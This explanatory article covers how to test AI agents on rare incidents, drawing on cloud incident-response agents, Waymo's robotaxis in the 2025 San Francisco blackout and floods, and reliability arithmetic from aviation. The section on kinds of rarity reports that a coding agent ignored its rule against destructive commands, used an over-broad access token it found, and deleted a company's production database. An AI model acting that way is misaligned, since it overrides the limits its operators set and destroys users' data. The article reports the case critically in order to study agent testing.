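# Testing AI agents on incidents too rare to appear in training data

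## Operational agents and the incidents missing from their data

An operational agent is an AI system that observes a running system and acts on it, with or without human approval. Some operational agents drive cars. Others maintain cloud services, the large shared computer systems behind most websites and apps. Engineers use the word "incident" for an episode in which a system fails, or is about to fail, and someone or something must respond. Agents learn largely from records of the past, which often contain few or no examples of the most damaging types of incident. To learn how an agent would behave in one of these incidents, people must either estimate its behavior from other evidence or cause the incident on purpose.

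### What an on-call agent does

Cloud agents have taken over part of site reliability engineering (SRE), a job that began at Google more than twenty years ago. The *Introduction* to Google's book on the subject defines SRE as the result of asking a software engineer to design an operations team. An SRE team keeps a service available and fast, monitors it, plans its capacity, manages changes to it and responds to emergencies. The engineer on call should face at most two events in a shift of 8 to 12 hours. After any significant event, the team writes a post-mortem, an account of what happened, what caused it and what should change. By Google's count, roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system.

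An engineer responding to an incident usually cannot see its cause directly and has to work from telemetry, the data that a system emits about itself. *Building AI Agents for Autonomous Clouds* (Shetty, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists the traditional forms of telemetry. Metrics track the health of each component over time, logs are the text records that programs write as they run, and traces follow a single request from one component to the next. The paper divides a typical incident into detection, triage (sending it to the right team), diagnosis (finding the root cause) and mitigation (restoring service). Mitigation can come before diagnosis. For example, undoing the latest software release may restore service before anyone knows what was wrong with the release.

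Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes an agent doing this work in a post titled *Leverage Agentic AI for Autonomous Incident Response with AWS DevOps Agent*. An alarm goes off at a small service that shortens web addresses because too many requests are ending in server errors. The agent forms hypotheses and checks them against the telemetry and the code history. It finds that the database is rejecting writes beyond its set capacity, and that a code change that writes to the database in batches went live 47 minutes before the rejections began. Within five minutes of the alarm, the agent has posted the cause to the team's chat channel and suggested either adding database capacity or returning to the earlier code. AWS sells the agent and chose the application, so the demonstration is better evidence of the order of the steps than of how well agents perform them.

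In that demonstration a human still has to apply the remedy, but other agents apply it themselves. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an agent at Google that carries out a mitigation, waits for a set period and checks whether the alert has cleared. If the incident is still going on, the agent investigates again and looks for another mitigation. If it cannot find the root cause, it escalates the incident to a human, along with the history of its investigation. Microsoft lets customers of its Azure SRE Agent choose whether the agent asks before it acts or acts alone. In March 2026 Microsoft reported that more than 1,300 such agents on its own services had mitigated more than 35,000 incidents.

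### Faults, failures and synthetic incidents

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard engineering definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure is the event in which a service, as its users perceive it, departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Many errors never reach users, and a fault can lie dormant without causing an error. In the AWS example, the fault is the batch-writing code, the refused writes are errors, and the failure begins when visitors get an error page instead of the site they wanted. The incident is the whole episode, including the response.

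A synthetic incident is one that people produce on purpose, by simulation or fault injection, to train or test a responder. The practice is older than AI agents. Google prepares its on-call engineers with a role-playing exercise called the "Wheel of Misfortune". Fault injection goes further than role play by introducing a fault into the system, such as a wrong network setting, to see how the system or its operator responds.

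Shetty and colleagues recommend injecting faults into live services partly because this produces new telemetry, which cannot already be in a language model's training data. The type of fault is much less likely to be new to the model, which may have read many descriptions of wrong network settings, for example. An incident type is unseen if it is absent from the agent's training data, from the agent's tests and from the operator's records, so new logs alone do not make it unseen.

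### Three kinds of rarity

Sometimes the situation itself is rare, such as a blackout that knocks out traffic lights across much of a city. One such blackout stalled Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025. Few operators have data from more than a handful of such days.

Sometimes every part of an incident is familiar and only the combination is new. A short timeout, a high retry limit, heavy traffic and a brief shortage of processor time are each routine. Together they can cause a retry storm, in which requests time out and programs resend them all at once. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) creates one from exactly these conditions. The storm sustains itself after the processor shortage that triggered it ends. New combinations are hard to avoid because so many are possible. An operator who has dealt many times with each of 50 conditions still faces 1,225 possible pairs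 and 19,600 possible triples. Most are harmless, but nobody can test them all to find the harmful ones.

An agent can also do something rare in an ordinary situation. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy where developers can try changes safely, when it ran into a credential problem. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes the task as routine and adds that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The agent nonetheless tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume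 at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database, and the founder says the deletion took nine seconds.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, explains why nothing stopped the command. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that gave it access to everything in the account, far more than the work required. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent from one program to another took effect at once. The founder at first believed that the backups were gone too, but Abdelwahab writes that they only looked unavailable and that Railway also kept copies elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full, and now delays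 all such deletions by 48 hours.

When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. This doesn't establish the cause, because a language model can produce a fitting apology whatever the cause was, and Live Science rightly treats the statement with caution. It is also unclear how rare the deletion was. Estimating a rate would require counting the credential problems that coding agents handled harmlessly. The founder thought the deletion was part of a pattern and pointed to earlier reports of Cursor ignoring its users' rules.

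These differences affect how well a safeguard works. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes network agents at a major cloud provider that use statistical methods to detect incidents unlike known patterns and pass them to humans. This should help with a rare situation, which tends to look unusual from the start. It may help less with a new combination, where each signal looks normal on its own. It would probably not help at all in a case like the one at PocketOS, because there was nothing unusual to detect until the agent acted. Testing for that behaviour requires a great many ordinary tasks or a way to estimate how often a model will take a very rare action.

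### Rare in operation and rare in text

Most new operational agents for cloud services are built on language models, which learn from very large collections of text. How often an incident happens in real use can differ greatly from how often people have written about it where a model's developers could collect the text.

The PocketOS deletion was a rare incident that was widely written about. It happened once, to one small company, but within days there were news reports, a long technical explanation from the cloud provider, and an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Many famous outages are similar. No single firm has had the same one twice, but engineers across the industry have read the post-mortems, and language models have very likely trained on them.

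The reverse case gets less attention but may be more common. A private system can have a fault that its engineers fix every month but that no public text describes. Malik calls the engineers' expertise "tribal knowledge" and notes that it is often undocumented. His system has to acquire it by observing engineers as they resolve incidents and turning the repeated patterns into written procedures. AWS describes a service disruption at one of its customers, Western Governors University, that was caused by the configuration of one function. The relevant knowledge was in internal documentation that nobody had discovered. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that, for similar reasons, Google trains its models further on its own tools and common failure patterns, and lets them look up current internal documents during an incident.

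An operator therefore cannot identify an agent's weak spots from its own incident history. The outage engineers fear most may be well covered in the model's training data, while a mundane local fault may be new to the model. The model's developer cannot identify the weak spots from the training data either, because the developer does not know what happens inside each customer's systems. Monitoring can also have gaps. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that alerts built on metrics, logs and traces tend to catch only known failure modes, because engineers usually add them after something has gone wrong. An agent that waits for an alert may never start work on an incident that no alert covers.

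Plentiful text about an incident is some reason to expect an agent to handle it better, but it is weak evidence about what the agent will do. A post-mortem explains the cause with hindsight and leaves out most of the false leads, while an agent handling the incident has to sort through those leads to find the cause. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume even though its instructions contained a rule against destructive commands, which is much more direct guidance than a post-mortem.

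### Two questions, and what an average leaves out

Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. For an operational agent, this suggests asking how often it will fail and what it will do in a given unfamiliar incident, two questions that need different evidence. An insurer could manage with a good estimate of the failure rate alone, but an engineer deciding whether to give an agent access to the main database needs to know what it will do in a particular incident.

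Published resolution rates for agents already in service are high. Malik reports that his system resolves more than 90% of incidents without human intervention, but this figure covers well-understood failure modes, and he says that novel failures still require human expertise. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026), a study of operations in cloud networks, gives a figure of 96.6% for "qualified" incidents. Its system handled 12 categories of incident at launch and 47 six months later. An incident of a type that nobody has thought of belongs to no category, so it cannot lower the 96.6% figure.

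Even if the score did count every incident, the overall failure rate would be p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + …, where each p is the share of incidents that belong to one type and each f is the probability that the agent fails on that type. The shares make up the operating distribution, meaning how often each situation arises in real use. A hypothetical agent that resolves 97% of routine incidents but always fails on one unfamiliar type, which accounts for one incident in a thousand, would score 96.9% overall. Few people would notice the difference of 0.1 percentage points. But if a failure on the unfamiliar type causes 10,000 times the loss of a routine failure, that type accounts for more than 99% of the expected loss.

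Another weakness of benchmark averages as estimates of a failure rate is that they depend on the mix of incidents the designers choose. Clark and colleagues, whose benchmark injects faults into live systems, found that agents' results differed by up to 40% between kinds of failure. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) changes the mix more drastically. It notes that the best agents already reach 72.6% success in diagnosis and 78.5% in mitigation on isolated incidents. When faults arrive continuously and overlap, the best score is 41.3 out of 100. The scales differ, so the size of the drop means little, but an operator whose incidents overlap would be unwise to base plans on the higher figures.

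An agent's average success rate gives little information about what it will do in one unfamiliar incident. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so a complete prediction would list the possible actions and the probability of each. A success rate measures only how often incidents are resolved. For example, two agents might each leave three incidents in a hundred unresolved, but in those cases one stops and calls an engineer while the other deletes the storage volume.

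## The 2025 San Francisco blackout and Waymo's robotaxis

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the affected area. Many robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped at intersections or in traffic lanes and blocked other vehicles, including an ambulance. The cars had a rule for crossing at dark signals that usually worked, but it sometimes required a human's approval. That evening, the cars requested approval faster than Waymo's staff could give it.

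### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, asked Waymo how many cars had stopped and why. In its answer of 30 January, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 cars spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 11 PM. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks the company's remote assistance staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits until someone replies.

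Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon and saw no notable problems for several hours. At about 3 PM it began calling cars back to the depot, but only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, and replies slowed. At about 5:55 PM Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park the cars or bring them back. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

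The commission counts a "stoppage event" when a car stands still for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the blackout area during those eleven hours, an average of almost two for each of the 829 cars. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the retrievals at 63 or more. It apparently mistook stops for cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

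The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post from three days after the outage began. Waymo cautions that not all the stops had to do with dark signals, so the ratio of about one stop for every four or five crossings doesn't show how often dark signals caused stops. Some stops may have come from congestion, erratic human drivers or a stationary vehicle ahead. The 96% figure doesn't show how long the stops lasted, because a car that drove on after three minutes counts the same as one that drove on after forty. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

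Some of the consequences appear in the city's own records. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written together with the city's emergency services, list 42 separate incidents involving robotaxis between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them a Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles lost 41 minutes. Three incidents affected the fire department:

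- At about 2:20 PM the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car in the way and had to spend time moving it.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 PM met a disabled Waymo car on its route and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo car blocked a unit on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher who called the company for help was still on hold at 5:53 PM, 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

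The agency admits it cannot cleanly separate the harm done by the cars from that done by the blackout. It also believes its count is too low, because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. The incident at the substation happened more than two hours before requests surged, so overloaded staff cannot have caused every blocked street.

### How the backlog grew

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters within days that he saw no software failure in the cars. He called the incident an "operational management failure", Fortune reported, because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

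Waymo gave a similar explanation. The company had introduced the confirmation requests in its early days out of caution, and they had worked well in smaller outages, but on 20 December a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Waymo said it was adapting the procedure to the current size of its fleet.

Remote assistance staff respond to requests rather than monitoring the cars, and the car's software can accept or reject their advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for about 43 cars. That may be ample if requests are rare and spread out, but outsiders can't check whether they are. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies how often their cars need such help, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat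 Operators*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that four people each take one minute to handle a request, so together they can handle four a minute. On an ordinary evening, one request arrives per minute and cars rarely have to wait. During a blackout, five arrive per minute, so the backlog grows by one request every minute.

The backlog now grows by one car every minute. In general, if r requests arrive per minute and the staff can handle c, the backlog after t minutes is (r − c) × t, and a new request waits (r − c) × t / c minutes before anyone looks at it. After four minutes, the wait is one minute. The reply takes another minute, so every car that sends a request after that stands still for more than two minutes, long enough to be counted in the commission's statistics. After an hour, 60 cars are waiting and a new request waits 15 minutes, even though the staff are working as fast as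 before and demand exceeds their capacity by only 25%.

The backlog also lasts longer than the surge in requests that caused it. If requests fall back to one per minute after that hour, the staff reduce the backlog by three cars a minute and need another 20 minutes to clear it. This may partly explain why SFMTA found the most incident reports between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended its service.

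In reality, requests would not keep arriving at a constant rate. A waiting car sends no new requests, which slows the growth of the backlog, but it may also obstruct other cars, which then need help. In pictures from that evening, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that staff might have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is hard if the system treats each car separately. He suspects that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests can cause much longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

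Waymo's telephone line for police, firefighters and ambulance crews was also overloaded that evening. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 PM and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers could have told Waymo which cars to move first, but they were on hold for most of that time.

### Why a test with one car would have missed it

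The number of other cars waiting for the same staff mattered most on 20 December, and in a track test with one car and one dark signal, that number would always be zero. The car would stop and send a request, a staff member would reply within seconds, and the car would cross safely. Testers could repeat this a thousand times, at night, in rain and with pedestrians about, and the car might pass every time. That result would be correct within those limits, and the 7,000 successful crossings that day would support it.

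More runs of the same test would not help, nor would more miles of ordinary driving, even enough to prove that a car is safe. In ordinary traffic, cars need help for unrelated reasons and at different times, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same reason to request help within the same hour. In the invented example, half as many cars would have sent 2.5 requests a minute, and the staff would have kept up even though the cars and signals were the same.

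Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) said broken traffic lights should be routine for a self-driving car. But a blackout that affected hundreds of cars at once was rare, and it had no close precedent in Waymo's operations. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had already described the danger in writing, and had called for emergency plans that accounted for overwhelmed remote assistants, loss of communications and robotaxis obstructing the road.

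A fairly cheap synthetic incident would probably have exposed the weakness. Waymo could have sent its remote staff several hundred simulated confirmation requests within an hour and measured how long the replies took, without putting any cars on the road. The same holds for any operational agent that hands unfamiliar incidents to a human. Testing whether one copy escalates correctly is little help in predicting what happens when hundreds escalate at once, as they would in a large outage.

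### The repairs, and the earthquake

Waymo reported two technical changes in its January filing. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so the company can react sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. At the March hearing, Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said that cars informed of a regional outage no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also said it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

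The alert could shorten the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension, and the regional marking removes much of the load. But the marking also removes a human check that Waymo had added for safety. The 7,000 crossings are only partial evidence that the cars can do without that check, because a person approved some of them.

The changes are also specific to blackouts, but Koopman argued that a regulator that has seen a company get a blackout wrong should require "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports his remarks and those of Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, who wants the government to ensure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

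An earthquake could knock out traffic signals as a blackout does, and also block roads, start fires and bring down the mobile networks that connect the cars to staff. Axios reported that the December outage knocked out some mobile service. If a car cannot receive messages, a larger staff or a regional marking would not help it, and it must rely on its default behavior for when nobody replies.

Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the current proceeding should address. The city disagreed, and SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet. It also asked the state to make companies test those plans with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, if an agency asks, on the road. Such exercises could reveal a shortage of staff or a phone line that nobody answers, though they would not prove that the plans would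 work in an earthquake.

Waymo had another fleet-wide failure after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Dozens of its cars stalled in San Francisco's holiday traffic, and several ran out of charge (The Next Web, *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4*, 2026). An alert that counts requests about dark traffic signals would not have helped much.

### A simulator for scenes the fleet has never recorded

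In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a tool for testing its cars in rare situations. A world model is a generative model that predicts how a scene will change in response to an agent's actions. Waymo built this one on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind had trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce what its own cars' sensors would record, including camera images and data from lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

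Most simulators for self-driving cars learn only from the company's own recordings, which contain few disasters. Genie was trained on a broader range of videos, so Waymo can use it to generate scenes that its fleet has never encountered. The examples in the announcement include a tornado, an elephant, a raging fire, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

Engineers can control a simulated scene in three ways. They can change what the car does, for instance to see whether it could safely have kept going where it actually yielded. They can rearrange the roads, the signals and the other road users. They can also describe in words the weather, time of day or whole scene they want. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed in the same place.

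The announcement consists of demonstrations. Waymo published no figures in it for how closely the generated scenes match reality, how its driving software performed in them, or how well that performance predicts behavior on the road. These gaps matter more for a world model than for a conventional simulator, according to Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*. Engineers build a conventional simulator from explicit physics and can measure its errors against recorded data. A generative world model has learned its physics, and when it invents a new scene there is no recording to compare it with. They propose five levels of evidence:

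- L0: the scenes look plausible and stay coherent over time.
- L1: different actions by the car lead to correspondingly different outcomes.
- L2: the developers state the conditions and the length of simulation for which the outcomes are valid, and the simulator refuses to judge anything else.
- L3: when a test goes wrong, the developers can tell whether the simulator or the driving software was at fault.
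- L4: within the stated conditions, measurements show that results in simulation predict results in the real world.

Waymo's videos are mainly evidence for L0. Oefinger and colleagues tested two other driving world models, Vista and Epona, and found that L0 is a poor guide to the rest. The model with better visual quality was worse at following the car's actions. Two models are a small sample, and neither is Waymo's. A plausible reason for the result is that world models learn mostly from recordings of what drivers chose to do, so their predictions are least reliable for actions that drivers seldom take. A model trained on few recordings of cars entering deep water has little basis for predicting what happens when one does.

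The blackout points to another limit of the published scenes, which all follow a single car. However accurate they are, they leave out the queue for remote assistance, so simulating a dark traffic signal this way would miss the same problem as the test track.

### Floods on real roads

Waymo's cars encountered real floods within months of the announcement. On the night of 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove onto a flooded road and was swept into a waterway. Another had got stuck in high water in the city about two weeks earlier, GovTech reported. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car swept away on 20 April had detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going, on a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Waymo recalled the driving system on 3,791 vehicles because they might do the same on other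 fast roads. As an interim remedy, it restricted where and when the cars could drive if flooding was likely.

The car detected the water but mistakenly kept driving, so it might well have passed a test of whether it could recognize a flood. To catch the mistake, a simulation would have needed a fast road instead of a cul-de-sac, and water that affected the car as real water does.

In May Waymo suspended service in six US cities after its cars had driven on flooded roads despite the restrictions, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Footage from Atlanta showed one car standing in water almost up to its headlights. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* that the company was updating its software for detecting flooded roads.

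When streets flooded in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, at least one car stopped in front of water spouting from the street and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, also quotes a passenger whose car had pulled over at least ten times in an hour and a half. The passenger could no longer reach Waymo's support staff and guessed that too many people were calling at once. If so, the human fallback was overloaded again, eleven months after the blackout, but one passenger's guess is weak evidence. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at around 11 AM, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026).

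This does not show that the World Model failed. News reports cover the cars that got stuck and not those that turned around in time, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Waymo has not said in its announcement or its recall report whether it had simulated a flooded fast road before April. It may never have tried that scene, which would be a gap in its choice of tests, or the simulated car may have stopped where the real one drove on, which would be a fault in the simulator. Only Waymo's test records could show which happened.

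Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service before the next storm rather than rely on its cars to handle it. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that the pause was to begin on Monday, 23 November, ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides. A company can pause service in advance only if it has a forecast, and blackouts and earthquakes usually come without one.

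## Flight-critical software: what failure-free testing can show

Aviation engineers had to deal with failures too rare to observe long before robotaxis existed. A common requirement for critical equipment on civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend this figure as reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If 1,000 aircraft flew for 30 years with equipment that only just met the requirement, there would still be about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. The best possible test result is no failures, and the same arithmetic determines how much that result proves for a flight computer and for an agent that handles incidents.

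### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that an agent fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long run without failures is unlikely if p is large, so it is evidence against large values of p. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have given the observed result a probability below 5%. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

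Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication. A surgeon who has had no such complication in 100 operations cannot rule out a rate of 3%.

Testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that an agent fails in fewer than one incident in 10,000. If the agent fails one trial, they need about 47,000 in total. At five minutes per simulated incident, 30,000 trials would take 104 days on one test system, or about a day on a hundred. That is feasible, although someone also has to judge whether the agent responded correctly each time.

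The 95% means that an agent with a true failure rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, because that probability also depends on how likely a low rate was before the test.

### A billion hours

Under the rule of three, showing a rate of one failure per billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours, which is more than 340,000 years on one machine. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued that such testing is infeasible at a 1991 conference, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and at greater length in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during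 a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

Engineers had hoped to get around this by fixing each fault they found and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six versions. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and the last one would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.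 Faults that cause frequent failures are found early. The ones that remain are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less.

Another hope was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the aircraft follows the majority. If each program fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing cannot establish independence either. Butler and Finelli describe programs that fail together once in ten million hours. Such programs would probably run for 100 years without a joint failure, and an engineer who took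 this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

Failure-free testing takes less time for systems that seldom have to act, provided each test runs quickly. A flight controller processes about ten inputs a second. If a system with the same limit on failures per hour received only one input a day, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's test would take 1.3 years. An on-call agent also seldom acts, but at five minutes per incident, the same test would take almost 4,000 years. Sampling methods that make failures more common in simulation can reduce the number of trials.

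Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt was now about the test equipment and how to decide which answers were correct. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget.

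### Even odds for the next thousand incidents

Littlewood and Strigini preferred to ask directly how likely a system with a clean record is to stay clean. Their approach is Bayesian: it starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and revises those probabilities in the light of the test. Suppose that nothing else is known about the system, and that every failure rate λ is equally plausible at the start. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). For a given λ, the chance of another t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Averaging this over all values of λ gives

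P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. An agent that has handled 1,000 incidents without a failure has about even odds of handling the next 1,000 without one, and a 1 in 11 chance of doing so for the next 10,000.

The 50% chance depends on which prior is used to represent ignorance. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to low failure rates and raises the chance to 71%. Both figures are far too low for an aircraft. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting recommendations when no failures have occurred, and they advise using whatever real information is available.

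Real prior information helps only if it is already strong. Littlewood and Strigini consider an engineer who has tested a system for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the engineer must have believed before the test that it had a 46% chance of lasting that long, so the test raises the estimate by only about four percentage points.

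### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure calculation to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google had 55 cars at the time, and its fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

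Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) report in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020. At the pace Kalra and Paddock assumed, the 3,000 cars that Waymo had in February 2026 would cover 275 million miles in about five months, though real taxis would take longer because they also have to wait and recharge. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on an engineers' mailing list, Jones (2025) called the 400-year figure "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for one hour a day, 250 days a year, would need only 14 years.

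Jones is right that 100 cars is an arbitrary number. But Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what a company could demonstrate before releasing its cars to the public, and fleets of that size exist only after release. Strigini, in the same exchange, agreed that the car and its surroundings normally change during testing. He still found the calculation useful as a best case, because a claim without enough evidence even under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

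### How often new types of incident arrive

Operators of AI agents may also want to know how often an incident will be of a type they have never recorded. They can estimate this by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of recorded incidents. If an operator has recorded 400 incidents, and 60 of them were the only one of their type, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 60/400, or 15%.

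This works because 60 of the 400 incidents, or 15%, were the only ones of their type. Each of those 60 would have been new to an operator who had seen the other 399. The next incident is in nearly the same position, so it has about a 15% chance of being a new type. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good developed it further. Ecologists use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how many animals in an area belong to undiscovered species.

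Marcel Böhme brought the Good–Turing estimate to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which studies fuzzing, the practice of running a program on a huge number of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. He treats each distinct program behavior as a species. If a long fuzzing campaign has found no error, testers can still estimate the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input would expose one. An input that exposed the first error would also be the first of its species, so the residual risk cannot be higher than the chance of finding a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore treats the Good–Turing estimate of that chance as an upper bound on the residual risk.

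A fuzzer can generate millions of inputs in the same way, whereas an operator may need years to collect 400 incidents. The answer also depends on how engineers define a type. They will find fewer one-off types if they count every full disk as the same type than if they separate disks filled by logs from disks filled by backups. An incident that is new to the operator may also be familiar to the agent from its training data, so 15% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate for incident types that are new to both.

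The estimate covers only how often new types of incident arrive. It does not measure how severe they will be or predict what the agent will do, since the calculation does not involve the agent. Two operators could both get 15%, one because employees keep mistyping a setting in new ways and the other because the system keeps losing customers' data in new ways.

### Updates and copies

These calculations all assume that incidents are independent and that the operating distribution is stable. The calculations about failures also assume that the agent stays the same. But companies update their models and run many copies of each, both of which weaken these assumptions.

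An update restarts the count of failure-free trials, because the 30,000 trials tested the old version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. A new model can be better on average and still fail at something its predecessor did well. Littlewood and Strigini had the same worry about bug fixes. A bad fix can do unlimited harm, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time again. An agent that handled 100 incidents a week would take almost six years to reach 30,000, and few operators would keep one model that long. Even if they did, a new tool or a change to the agent's instructions could alter its behavior.

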